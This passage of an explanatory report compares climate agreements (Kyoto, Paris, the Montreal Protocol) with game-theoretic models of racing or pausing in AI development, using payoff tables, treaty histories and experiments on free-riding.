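The newest figures show emissions levelling off. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) forecasts a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions this year, partly because the conflict with Iran has reduced oil use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) says a small rise is still possible, and that total CO2 emissions will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes once deforestation and other changes in land use are included. The longer trend is more encouraging, with total CO2 emissions growing by 0.3% a year over the past decade,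 compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before.

A study published alongside these figures, led by Corinne Le Quéré of the University of East Anglia, estimates that economic growth and changes in energy use would add about 2.6 billion tonnes of CO2 a year between 2025 and 2028, according to the Chinese broadcaster 央广网 in *《自然·气候变化》刊发研究显示* (2026). On current trends, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles would offset 64% of that. Countries could raise this to about 80% by adopting them faster, but that still would not make emissions fall.

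Supporters of green growth expect the pace to improve. The IPCC notes that solar, wind and batteries became cheaper and spread faster than experts had predicted. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that switching to clean electricity could cut around 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost. The remaining 40%, from sources such as aviation, shipping and agriculture, is harder to cut.

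Keeping warming to about 1.5°C would require retiring or replacing many existing power stations, factories and vehicles early, whether or not economies keep growing. The IPCC estimated that they would emit 660 billion tonnes of CO2 over their normal lifetimes, more than the 510 billion tonnes it allowed for that limit.

### Who should slow down first

Which country looks most responsible for climate change depends on whether one counts total emissions or emissions per person. Kizhakedath gives UNEP's estimates for 2025, which cover all greenhouse gases but exclude land-use change. China emitted 16.1 billion tonnes, the United States 6.0 billion and India 4.3 billion. Per person, the United States emitted 17.6 tonnes, China 11.4 and India 3.1, against a world average of 6.6.

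Poor countries also point to past emissions, because CO2 stays in the atmosphere for centuries. According to the IPCC, developed countries released 57% of the CO2 from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries released 0.4%. The descendants of early emitters inherited the wealth, and about 43% of all CO2 emissions since 1850 came after 1990, by which time governments had been warned. These facts weaken the reply that people in 1900 did not know they were doing harm.

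Poor countries also claim a right to develop as rich countries did. Ending extreme poverty would do little damage to the climate. The IPCC estimates that giving everyone access to modern energy would raise global emissions by a few percent at most. Growth beyond that point is harder to reconcile with protecting the climate, as hundreds of millions of people buy cars and air conditioners. The Global Carbon Project expects India's fossil emissions to rise by 4.4% this year and those of the United States and the European Union to fall.

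Vogel and Hickel's figure of 30% a year depends heavily on dividing the remaining carbon budget equally per person, which they consider the least that fairness requires. The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, or about 18 tonnes per person. At their 2019 rates of fossil and industrial emissions, people in developed countries (9.5 tonnes a year) would use up their shares in about two years and people in Africa (1.2 tonnes) in about 15. If countries instead divided the budget in proportion to their current emissions, everyone's share would last about three and a half years, but the highest emitters would be entitled to the largest shares.

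The 1992 UN climate convention adopts the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country must help protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead because they have contributed more to the problem and can better afford to act. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 therefore set binding targets only for developed countries, while under the Paris Agreement of 2015 every country sets its own target.

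The principle contains no formula, so a government can accept it and still dispute its own share. It has become harder to apply as some developing countries have grown richer. China now emits more per person than the European Union, which emitted 3.1 billion tonnes in 2025, about 7 tonnes per person. National averages also do not show who within a country is responsible. The IPCC attributes 36–45% of global emissions to the wealthiest tenth of the world's people, about a third of whom live in emerging economies.

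### Why climate treaties leave growth alone

No climate treaty requires a country to limit its economic growth as such. The 1992 convention commits its members to promoting an economic system that leads to "sustainable economic growth and development" in all of them, and it describes development and ending poverty as the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. Without such assurances, poor countries would have had good reason to see a climate treaty as a way of keeping them poor.

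Rich countries have their own reasons to refuse. Voters punish governments for recessions, and a country that stops growing while its rivals continue will gradually lose military and diplomatic influence. GDP would also be awkward to limit. Governments influence it only indirectly and calculate it themselves, so other countries would have trouble telling a broken promise from an unexpected boom. Above all, GDP is a poor measure of harm to the climate. A GDP limit would count a new hospital and a new coal mine the same way, whereas an emissions limit lets each country look for the cheapest way to cut emissions and keep whatever growth it can.

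States are more willing to discuss limits on a specific harmful thing than on wealth or power in general. In 1922, the naval powers limited battleships but not shipyards or steel industries. But even a narrow limit can be hard to agree on if it threatens growth. UNEP's path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while countries' current pledges would cut them by only 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

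A limit on training the most powerful AI systems is also specific, but governments expect those systems to bring both growth and military strength. Climate negotiators can point to solar panels and electric cars as substitutes for what they ask countries to give up. For AI, the substitutes would be weaker or more specialised systems, and governments will accept a limit more readily if they believe these systems can provide most of the benefits.

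## When racing is the rational choice and when pausing is

Whether racing is rational for a state depends largely on how big it thinks the risk is and what it expects its rival to do.

### One race at three levels of risk

Suppose two states each choose to race or pause. If both pause, each gets 50. If only one races, it wins 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning 100. But racing may cause a disaster, and then each state loses 100 instead.

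The table gives one state's average result under three assumptions about the risk. At a 10% risk, a state that races alone has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 100, for an average of 80.

| What the two states do | 10% risk | 40% risk | 20% risk with one racer, 60% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the other pauses | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| It pauses, the other races | −10 | −40 | −20 |
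| Both race | 35 | −10 | −40 |

At a 10% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing if its rival pauses (80 against 50) and also if its rival races (35 against −10). Both therefore race and get 35 each, although each would get 50 if both paused.

Racing alone becomes less attractive as the risk rises. At a 25% risk it is worth 50, the same as a mutual pause, and above 25% a state prefers to pause if its rival does too. But a state that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, because pausing would expose it to the same risk without any chance of the prize. In this trust dilemma, the higher the risk, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will pause. With these payoffs, a state facing a 30% risk should pause only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will. The threshold is 50% at a 40% risk and 22% at a 60% risk.

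A second racer may well add to the risk, since two states in a close race have less time for safety tests. Only the last column of the table includes this added risk. There, each state still does better by racing if its rival pauses (60 against 50), but does better by pausing if its rival races (−20 against −40). Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, for instance by starting early. A state should race if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pause. If both are that confident, both will race, and the risk of disaster will be 60%.

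The point at which a mutual pause becomes stable depends on three values:

**risk > (value of winning − value of a mutual pause) ÷ (value of winning + loss from disaster)**

With the payoffs above, this threshold is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. If disaster had a payoff of −900 instead of −100, the threshold would be 5%. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar calculation but counts a mutual pause as worth nothing. A pause is then stable when the risk is above 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and above 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that holding back makes sense only if the risk is well above 50%. On the post's assumptions, the threshold is that high only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

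The harm from losing the race affects how much trust a state needs, even though it does not appear in the formula. If that harm were 100 instead of zero, a state facing a 40% risk would have to be 67% sure that its rival would pause, instead of 50%.

If a state is certain that its rival will race, a higher risk may not deter it at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hit everyone, and finds that the size of the risk does not affect the decision to race. Similarly, in the first two risk columns of the table, racing against a rival that is sure to race beats pausing at any risk below 100%.

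### The original model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of this kind. In it, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how many precautions to take, from none to enough for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI is safe.

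The model also includes enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which skill and precautions matter about equally.

| | Risk if nobody knows how skilled any team is | Risk if everybody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |
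| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 42% |

The percentages depend on convenient assumptions, so they are useful for comparison but not as forecasts. More teams and more hostility usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowing more about who is ahead does too. A team has a strong reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is just behind, but without that information it can't tell whether cutting a corner would make any difference.

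Armstrong and colleagues leave out rivals so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory. The teams in their model also choose how cautious to be, rather than whether to race or pause.

### When a pause is in each state's own interest

Newer models often reduce the decision to a choice between racing and holding back. Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first, but its rival can still win. Acceleration by either country harms both equally.

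Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The gain is 20% of the 80-point difference, or 16. If the shared cost is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, both a normal pace and a race are stable, and the countries have to coordinate. A country therefore gains less by accelerating when it still has a reasonable chance of winning if it is careful, or when the country that comes second also does well.

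In a longer version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in any given round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, those earnings matter more, and cooperation becomes easier as long as a normal pace is also more profitable than racing. An agreement may be easier to reach while AGI still looks distant.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from a common justification for racing, the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race for this advantage would increase the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy, and that these risks make the race a trust dilemma.

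Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a disaster has to be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster in their model, and pausing removes it. A pause does not end the competition, because one state still eventually wins, only safely. They find four possible situations, which depend on the cost of disaster and on the gap between the two states:

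- *Preemption*: both states race.
- *Trust*: the states are in a trust dilemma.
- *Subversion*: the leading state pauses and the other one races to overtake it.
- *Safe harmony*: both states pause.

For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state would pause even if its rival raced. With twice as much uncertainty, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that sprints can no longer be confident of winning.

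These thresholds are not very high for anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see the risk as larger. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence is weaker than the model, because a government can easily sign a declaration or open an institute without being willing to give up a lead. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

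### How quickly a rival notices cheating

Models with a single decision leave out how a rival would respond to a state that breaks an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race between two companies that can change speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The companies can race, or *pace* themselves by moving only as fast as safety research.

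Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a company's profits by 20%, a year of its rival's development lowers them by 10%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow about five percentage points a year faster than if both pace themselves: half of the difference between 20% and 10%. Now suppose that being ahead of safety research carries a fixed risk of disaster each year. The model gives three outcomes:

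- Below 5% a year, the extra growth is worth the risk, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.
- Above 10%, pacing is stable and constant racing is not, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

In the middle range, each company holds back because it expects that cheating would make its rival start racing. This threat is weaker if the rival takes a long time to find out, because a company that secretly speeds up builds a lead and keeps it even if its rival later races at full speed.

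The companies can tolerate a longer lag in detecting cheating when the risk is higher. If they discount future profits by 15% a year, then in the example above pacing lasts at a 7% yearly risk only if cheating is detected within about 4.7 years. At a 6% risk the limit is about two years, and at 5.5% about one. These limits are long because the rates in the example are low. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long.

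Sceptics of an AI treaty think a state could safely lag behind its rivals for only a very short time. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the AI analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a state months behind on AGI might never catch up. Ash adds that a country can answer a nuclear attack with its own missiles, but cannot suddenly build its own superintelligence after a rival has switched one on. If they are right, a threat to resume racing would deter cheating only if states could detect the cheating while the rival was still developing its system. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to track systems before release, though cross-border inspections raise secrecy problems.

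An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a company that stops cannot start again and that only further development is dangerous. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival were standing still. Each is willing to stop at that point because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If companies find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. With a shorter delay, they eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so both go somewhat too far.

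Each company may also suspect that its rival would never stop. In the paper's main example, the risk of disaster is about 63% a year if the model's unit of time is one year. Suppose news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average. If each company puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below 9%, both race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or never stop. Above 17%, the chance that two willing companies race forever falls quickly as trust grows.

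When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring can be worse than none, although only within a narrow range of trust. If each company sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, the two can stop together when detecting that a rival has stopped takes more than about 28 months. When detection takes between 7 and 28 months, the delay is short enough that both prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow.

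In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger comes from knowing how capable a rival is, while restraint in the newer models depends on knowing whether a rival has slowed down. Ideally, a monitoring system would show whether a rival has slowed down without revealing how capable it is.

### When states disagree about the risk

Most of these models assume that both states estimate the risk equally. When their estimates differ, one confident state is enough to start a race. If one state in the first table puts the risk at 10% and the other puts it at 40%, the first will race whatever the second does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but it races too because it expects the first to race. To get a pause, the more worried state has to change its rival's estimate of the risk or its rival's payoffs.

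The people building AI disagree about the risk. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

Public statements are also a poor guide to what people would do. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. Someone in a trust dilemma could say this sincerely, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it, since their best outcome is for everyone else to pause while they continue.

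### Leaders and laggards

A state that is behind has more to gain from taking risks. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If a disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6 times, both pause. Equally matched states are certain to pause only once the ratio reaches 8.9, so a clear lead can make restraint easier if both sides fear disaster enough.

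*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind tended to take more risks. Two players who always developed safely could expect 59 points each. Two who never did could expect 68 each if they avoided losing everything, so racing together gave a lower expected score only if the chance of that loss exceeded about 13%.

Restraint may also require the leader to give up its lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leading company slows down and waits while the trailing company keeps racing until it catches up. Companies might accept this to protect their profits, but a government that sees its lead as a matter of national survival would find it much harder. The paper's model leaves out any military use of a lead.

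### Companies and governments are not single actors

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous AI races, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, which is only partly true of the United States.

Companies have less reason than governments to hold back, because they do not bear most of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a company regards a disaster as no worse than losing the race, since either would put it out of business. With the payoffs in the first table, a mutual pause then becomes stable only above a 50% risk of disaster, instead of 25%.

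Competition within a country can also make development more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies split the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

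A government can restrain a race between companies by imposing the same rules on every company in its territory, a power that governments lack over each other. But politicians have their own reasons not to act. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which favours short-term decisions over what might be best for the country. A president seeking re-election has little to gain from a pause that slows economic growth now and prevents a disaster in ten years.

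### Racing against a rival who is not there

A state can also be wrong about whether its rival is racing. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and Air Force officers believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his country's missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election. Some American intelligence analysts had forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, which meant that the United States was ahead.

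The fear of a German bomb, which helped start the Manhattan Project, also turned out to be mistaken. Germany gave up on a large-scale effort in 1942, but Allied investigators confirmed this only in late 1944.

In the first table, at a 40% risk, a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race too, and gets 20 instead of the 50 it could have had by pausing. If the rival notices and starts racing, the first state's belief becomes true and both end up with −10.

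The missile gap also casts doubt on the idea that ignorance makes rivals more careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know nothing about each other make unbiased guesses. Many American officials instead assumed the worst, and politicians and the Air Force stood to gain from doing so. Even after getting better information, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. This suggests that fear of falling behind was only one motive for the build-up, and that reassurance alone might not have stopped it.

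For AI, the evidence about a rival's intentions is mixed. Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this as a reason not to pause alone. But a company's investment plan does not show that the Chinese government has decided to race for superintelligence, or that it would refuse to stop if the United States did. Chinese officials have to make the same judgement about the United States, where several companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence.

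## Free-riding in climate agreements and how the Montreal Protocol overcame it

Most models of an AI race involve two states or a few companies, but a climate agreement needs most of the world's nearly 200 countries to take part. In a group that large, each country is tempted to let the others cut emissions. Whether a treaty can overcome this depends on how much the cuts cost, how much they achieve, and what members can do to countries that stay out.

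### Why a voluntary treaty may attract few members

The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that when many countries share an environmental problem, a treaty that no outside authority can enforce does little better than no treaty. His later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), contains a simple version of the argument.

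Suppose ten identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut benefits every country by 4, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone gets 4 − 10 = −6, so none does. If all ten cut, each gets 40 − 10 = 30.

Suppose some of them sign a treaty and decide together whether to cut. Two members would get 8 − 10 = −2 each, so they would not cut. Three would get 12 − 10 = 2 each, so they would. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. But a fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 12 by staying out and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 as a member. The treaty therefore stays at three members, who gain 2 each, while the seven outsiders gain 12 each. Together the ten countries gain 90, out of a possible 300.

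In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each country. Here, 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so there are three members. The table keeps the cost at 10 and varies the benefit.

| Benefit of each cut to every country | Members of a stable treaty | Gain per country if all ten cut | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
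| 2.2 | 5 | 12 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 30% |
| 6 | 2 | 50 | 20% |

All ten countries join only when cooperation gains them very little. With a benefit of 1.1, nine countries would lose slightly by cutting, so the treaty would collapse if any country left. With a benefit of 6, two countries are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the other eight can stay out knowing that those two will still cut. Barrett concludes that countries find it hardest to cooperate when they have the most to gain.

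The ten countries could try to prevent this by agreeing that if anyone leaves, everyone stops cutting. If a country believed the threat, it would stay, because it would lose 30 by leaving. But the other nine would get 26 each if they kept cutting and nothing if they stopped, so they would probably keep cutting. A rule that the treaty takes effect only if all ten ratify it has the same weakness, because nine willing countries would rather change the rule than go without a treaty.

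Mason, Polasky and Tarui (2016) are more optimistic in *Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation*. In their model, a country that emits too much must make extra cuts for a while as the others emit more, and then everyone returns to the agreement. The others benefit from this punishment, so they have no reason to call it off. Under some conditions, the punishment can sustain full cooperation among any number of countries. But it works only if the offender would rather accept it than go on cheating. This condition can fail if governments care too little about the future and, less obviously, if they care a great deal about it.

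Two countries can always sustain an agreement in Barrett's model. If one stops cutting emissions, the other does better by stopping too, so each believes the other's threat to stop. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement between the United States and China, although the model assumes that each country can see what the other is doing.

Later models give similar results for larger groups. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports that under common assumptions about costs and benefits, at most three countries take part. More may join if members can also choose how long the treaty lasts, because they can sign a short treaty while important countries stay out. Short treaties are bad for everyone, since countries put off investing in clean energy to get looser limits in the next round of bargaining. The prospect of a short treaty therefore makes staying out less attractive.

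Real countries differ in size, wealth and exposure to climate change, so nobody should take the number three literally. The models are also hard to test because, by Harstad's count, there have been only two global climate agreements of this kind, Kyoto and Paris.

### The Kyoto Protocol

Kyoto set limits on industrialised countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012 that required an average cut of about 5%. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, compares each country's limit with its emissions in 2005. The table shows some of these figures, which exclude forests and other land use. For most countries the changes are from 1990.

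| | Kyoto limit | Emissions in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% |
| United States | −7% | +16.3% |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% |
| European Community | −8% | −1.5% |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% |

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. China, India and other developing countries joined, but the protocol did not limit their emissions. One American concern was *leakage*, the movement of a restrained activity to places that do not restrain it. If American steelmakers had to pay to reduce their emissions and Chinese steelmakers did not, some production would move to China, and global emissions would fall by less than American emissions did.

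Russia and Ukraine easily met their limits because their emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry. They could also sell their unused allowances, and a government that bought them could meet its own limit without any fall in global emissions.

The American refusal also weakened the treaty for those who stayed. Canada and Japan worried about losing business to American competitors and would not ratify without generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Barrett argues more generally that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial cuts, and that negotiators who fix one of these problems often make another worse.

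Canada still failed to comply. Its government ratified the protocol but did not adopt the policies needed to meet its limit. In December 2011 a later government announced that Canada would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty was too weak to prevent free-riding. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. But every country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so an offender could demand a looser limit that cancelled the penalty. It could also miss the next limit and carry the penalty forward again, or leave the agreement, as Canada did.

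Trade agreements are easier to enforce because the injured country can punish the violator. When the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against it and allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. If Europe had burned more coal to punish Canada for missing its Kyoto limit, it would have harmed itself and every other country too.

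Kyoto fits the theory reasonably well. Few countries accepted demanding limits, and most of the world benefited from whatever those countries did. But the theory does not explain why European countries did as much as they did. They may have had their own political reasons.

### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement takes nearly the opposite approach to Kyoto. Almost every country belongs, and each sets its own target, which it must update every five years. Governments report on their progress and experts review the reports, but countries face no penalty for setting a weak target or missing it. Harstad describes the change from Kyoto as a choice between a deep, narrow agreement and a broad, shallow one. A shallow agreement can be worthwhile if it attracts enough additional members.

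So far, the targets have been far too weak. Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to UNEP's latest summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Even if countries meet all their current targets, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes higher than on a path that keeps warming below 2°C, and 16 billion tonnes higher than on the most ambitious path UNEP still thinks possible, where warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Only about two-thirds of countries have submitted new targets.

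Under current policies, the world would be 2.8°C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). If every country kept its promises, warming would be 2.6°C, only about 0.2°C less.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. Its second withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, and its exit from the 1992 UN climate convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Eighteen members of the House of Representatives attended November's UN climate conference in Turkey to call for renewed cooperation, but they cannot change the country's status. The UNEP report's lead author expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century.

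Supporters of the Paris Agreement think it needs more time. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Nathaniel Keohane of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American think tank, argues that public targets and regular reporting put pressure on governments to act. Global emissions have grown more slowly since the agreement, but solar and wind power also became much cheaper over the same period, so the slowdown cannot all be credited to the agreement.

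Some researchers doubt that free-riding is the main obstacle. The political scientist Jessica Green argues in the same article that oil, gas and coal companies have blocked climate policy within countries, and that international cooperation will achieve little until governments deal with this. Barrett's explanation, that countries mainly fear doing the work while others free-ride, implies that they will do less when a large country leaves. They would mostly carry on if domestic politics matters more, as Green argues.

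The figures for 2025 slightly support Green. ABC News reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, while all the other large economies cut their emissions or slowed the increase. However, this is only one year, and the American withdrawal had not yet taken effect. Both explanations can be true, since a coal company can use the threat of foreign free-riding as an argument against domestic limits.

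### Experiments on uncertain danger thresholds

Fear of a catastrophe might make countries cooperate even without penalties. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg have tested this in laboratory games where players put poker chips, which stand for emissions cuts, into a common pot. If the pot reaches a threshold, everyone avoids the catastrophe and keeps a substantial sum. If it falls short, everyone loses most of their money.

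In experiments published in 2012, groups of ten played with a threshold of 150 chips, or with one anywhere between 100 and 200. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments of this kind and reports that groups usually coordinate well when they know the threshold, but when they don't, cooperation collapses and catastrophe is almost certain. Players who don't know the threshold still contribute more than they would if there were none.

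A simplified version shows why. Suppose each chip is worth 1 to the player who holds it, and each player loses 30 if there is a catastrophe. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 15 chips each, the last player can prevent the catastrophe by giving 15 too, which is better than losing 30. This is a trust dilemma, and it is fairly easy to solve if the players can talk.

Uncertainty about the threshold turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, no single contribution is decisive, and each extra chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. That reduction is worth 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the player who gives the chip. This is less than the chip itself is worth, so each player prefers to give nothing.

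Better science can reverse this, but only if it narrows the range enough. If the players learned that the threshold was between 140 and 160, each chip in that range would reduce the risk by five percentage points and be worth 1.5 to the player who gave it. If they learned only that it was between 120 and 180, each chip in that range would be worth 0.5, and they would still have reason to hold back.

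Barrett and Dannenberg ran another version shortly before the Paris Agreement to see whether its system of pledges and reviews would help. Again the players knew only a range for the threshold. They agreed on a collective goal, pledged their own contributions and reviewed each other's pledges. According to Inside Climate News, the reviews led players to set higher goals and make larger pledges. But most contributed less than they had pledged, and barely more than players who had no reviews.

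Unlike the students in these experiments, governments negotiate for decades, answer to voters and have reputations to protect. Even so, the experiments suggest that general agreement about a danger is not enough to prevent it. Governments also do not know how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a disaster, so the same problem could weaken an AI treaty with many members.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

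Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol.

The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. This protected early members from making sacrifices almost alone. The protocol entered into force on January 1, 1989.

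At first, industrialised members agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. They limited both production and consumption (defined as production plus imports minus exports). If they had limited only production, a country could have closed its factories and bought CFCs from a non-member. Members then repeatedly tightened the limits, and amended or adjusted the protocol seven times in its first 11 years. Industrialised countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Kyoto's limits lasted only five years, which was too short to influence the choice of a power station that will run for 40 years.

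The protocol also banned trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. The negotiators had planned to extend the ban to products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as some electronics, but dropped the idea because customs officers could not have identified these products. Barrett says members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members had good reason to keep out foreign CFCs, which would have undercut their own companies and undone their cuts.

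A threat alone was not enough to win over poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem and wanted affordable refrigerators. The protocol therefore gave them ten extra years to meet its limits. In 1990, members also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. India, which had been planning to expand its CFC industry, joined in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and the fund offered to pay for the switch away from CFCs.

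Payments can create a free-rider problem of their own, because each rich country would prefer the others to pay. In the ten-country example, a fourth country must be paid 6 to join, because it gets 12 outside the agreement and would get 6 inside. Its cut is worth 4 to each existing member, so two or three of them could share the payment and still gain, but none would pay it alone. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) argues that the Multilateral Fund shifted the problem from making rich countries cut their own emissions to making them pay for cuts elsewhere.

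Chemical companies eventually helped. DuPont, the largest American producer, no longer earned much from CFCs because its patents had expired, and it could hope to profit from new products. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the protocol until it was signed and thought it had blocked the deal. At an event on CFC alternatives that he held in Montreal before the signing, companies revealed almost nothing. After governments signed, the companies looked again at what they could make and found far more than they had expected.

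Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

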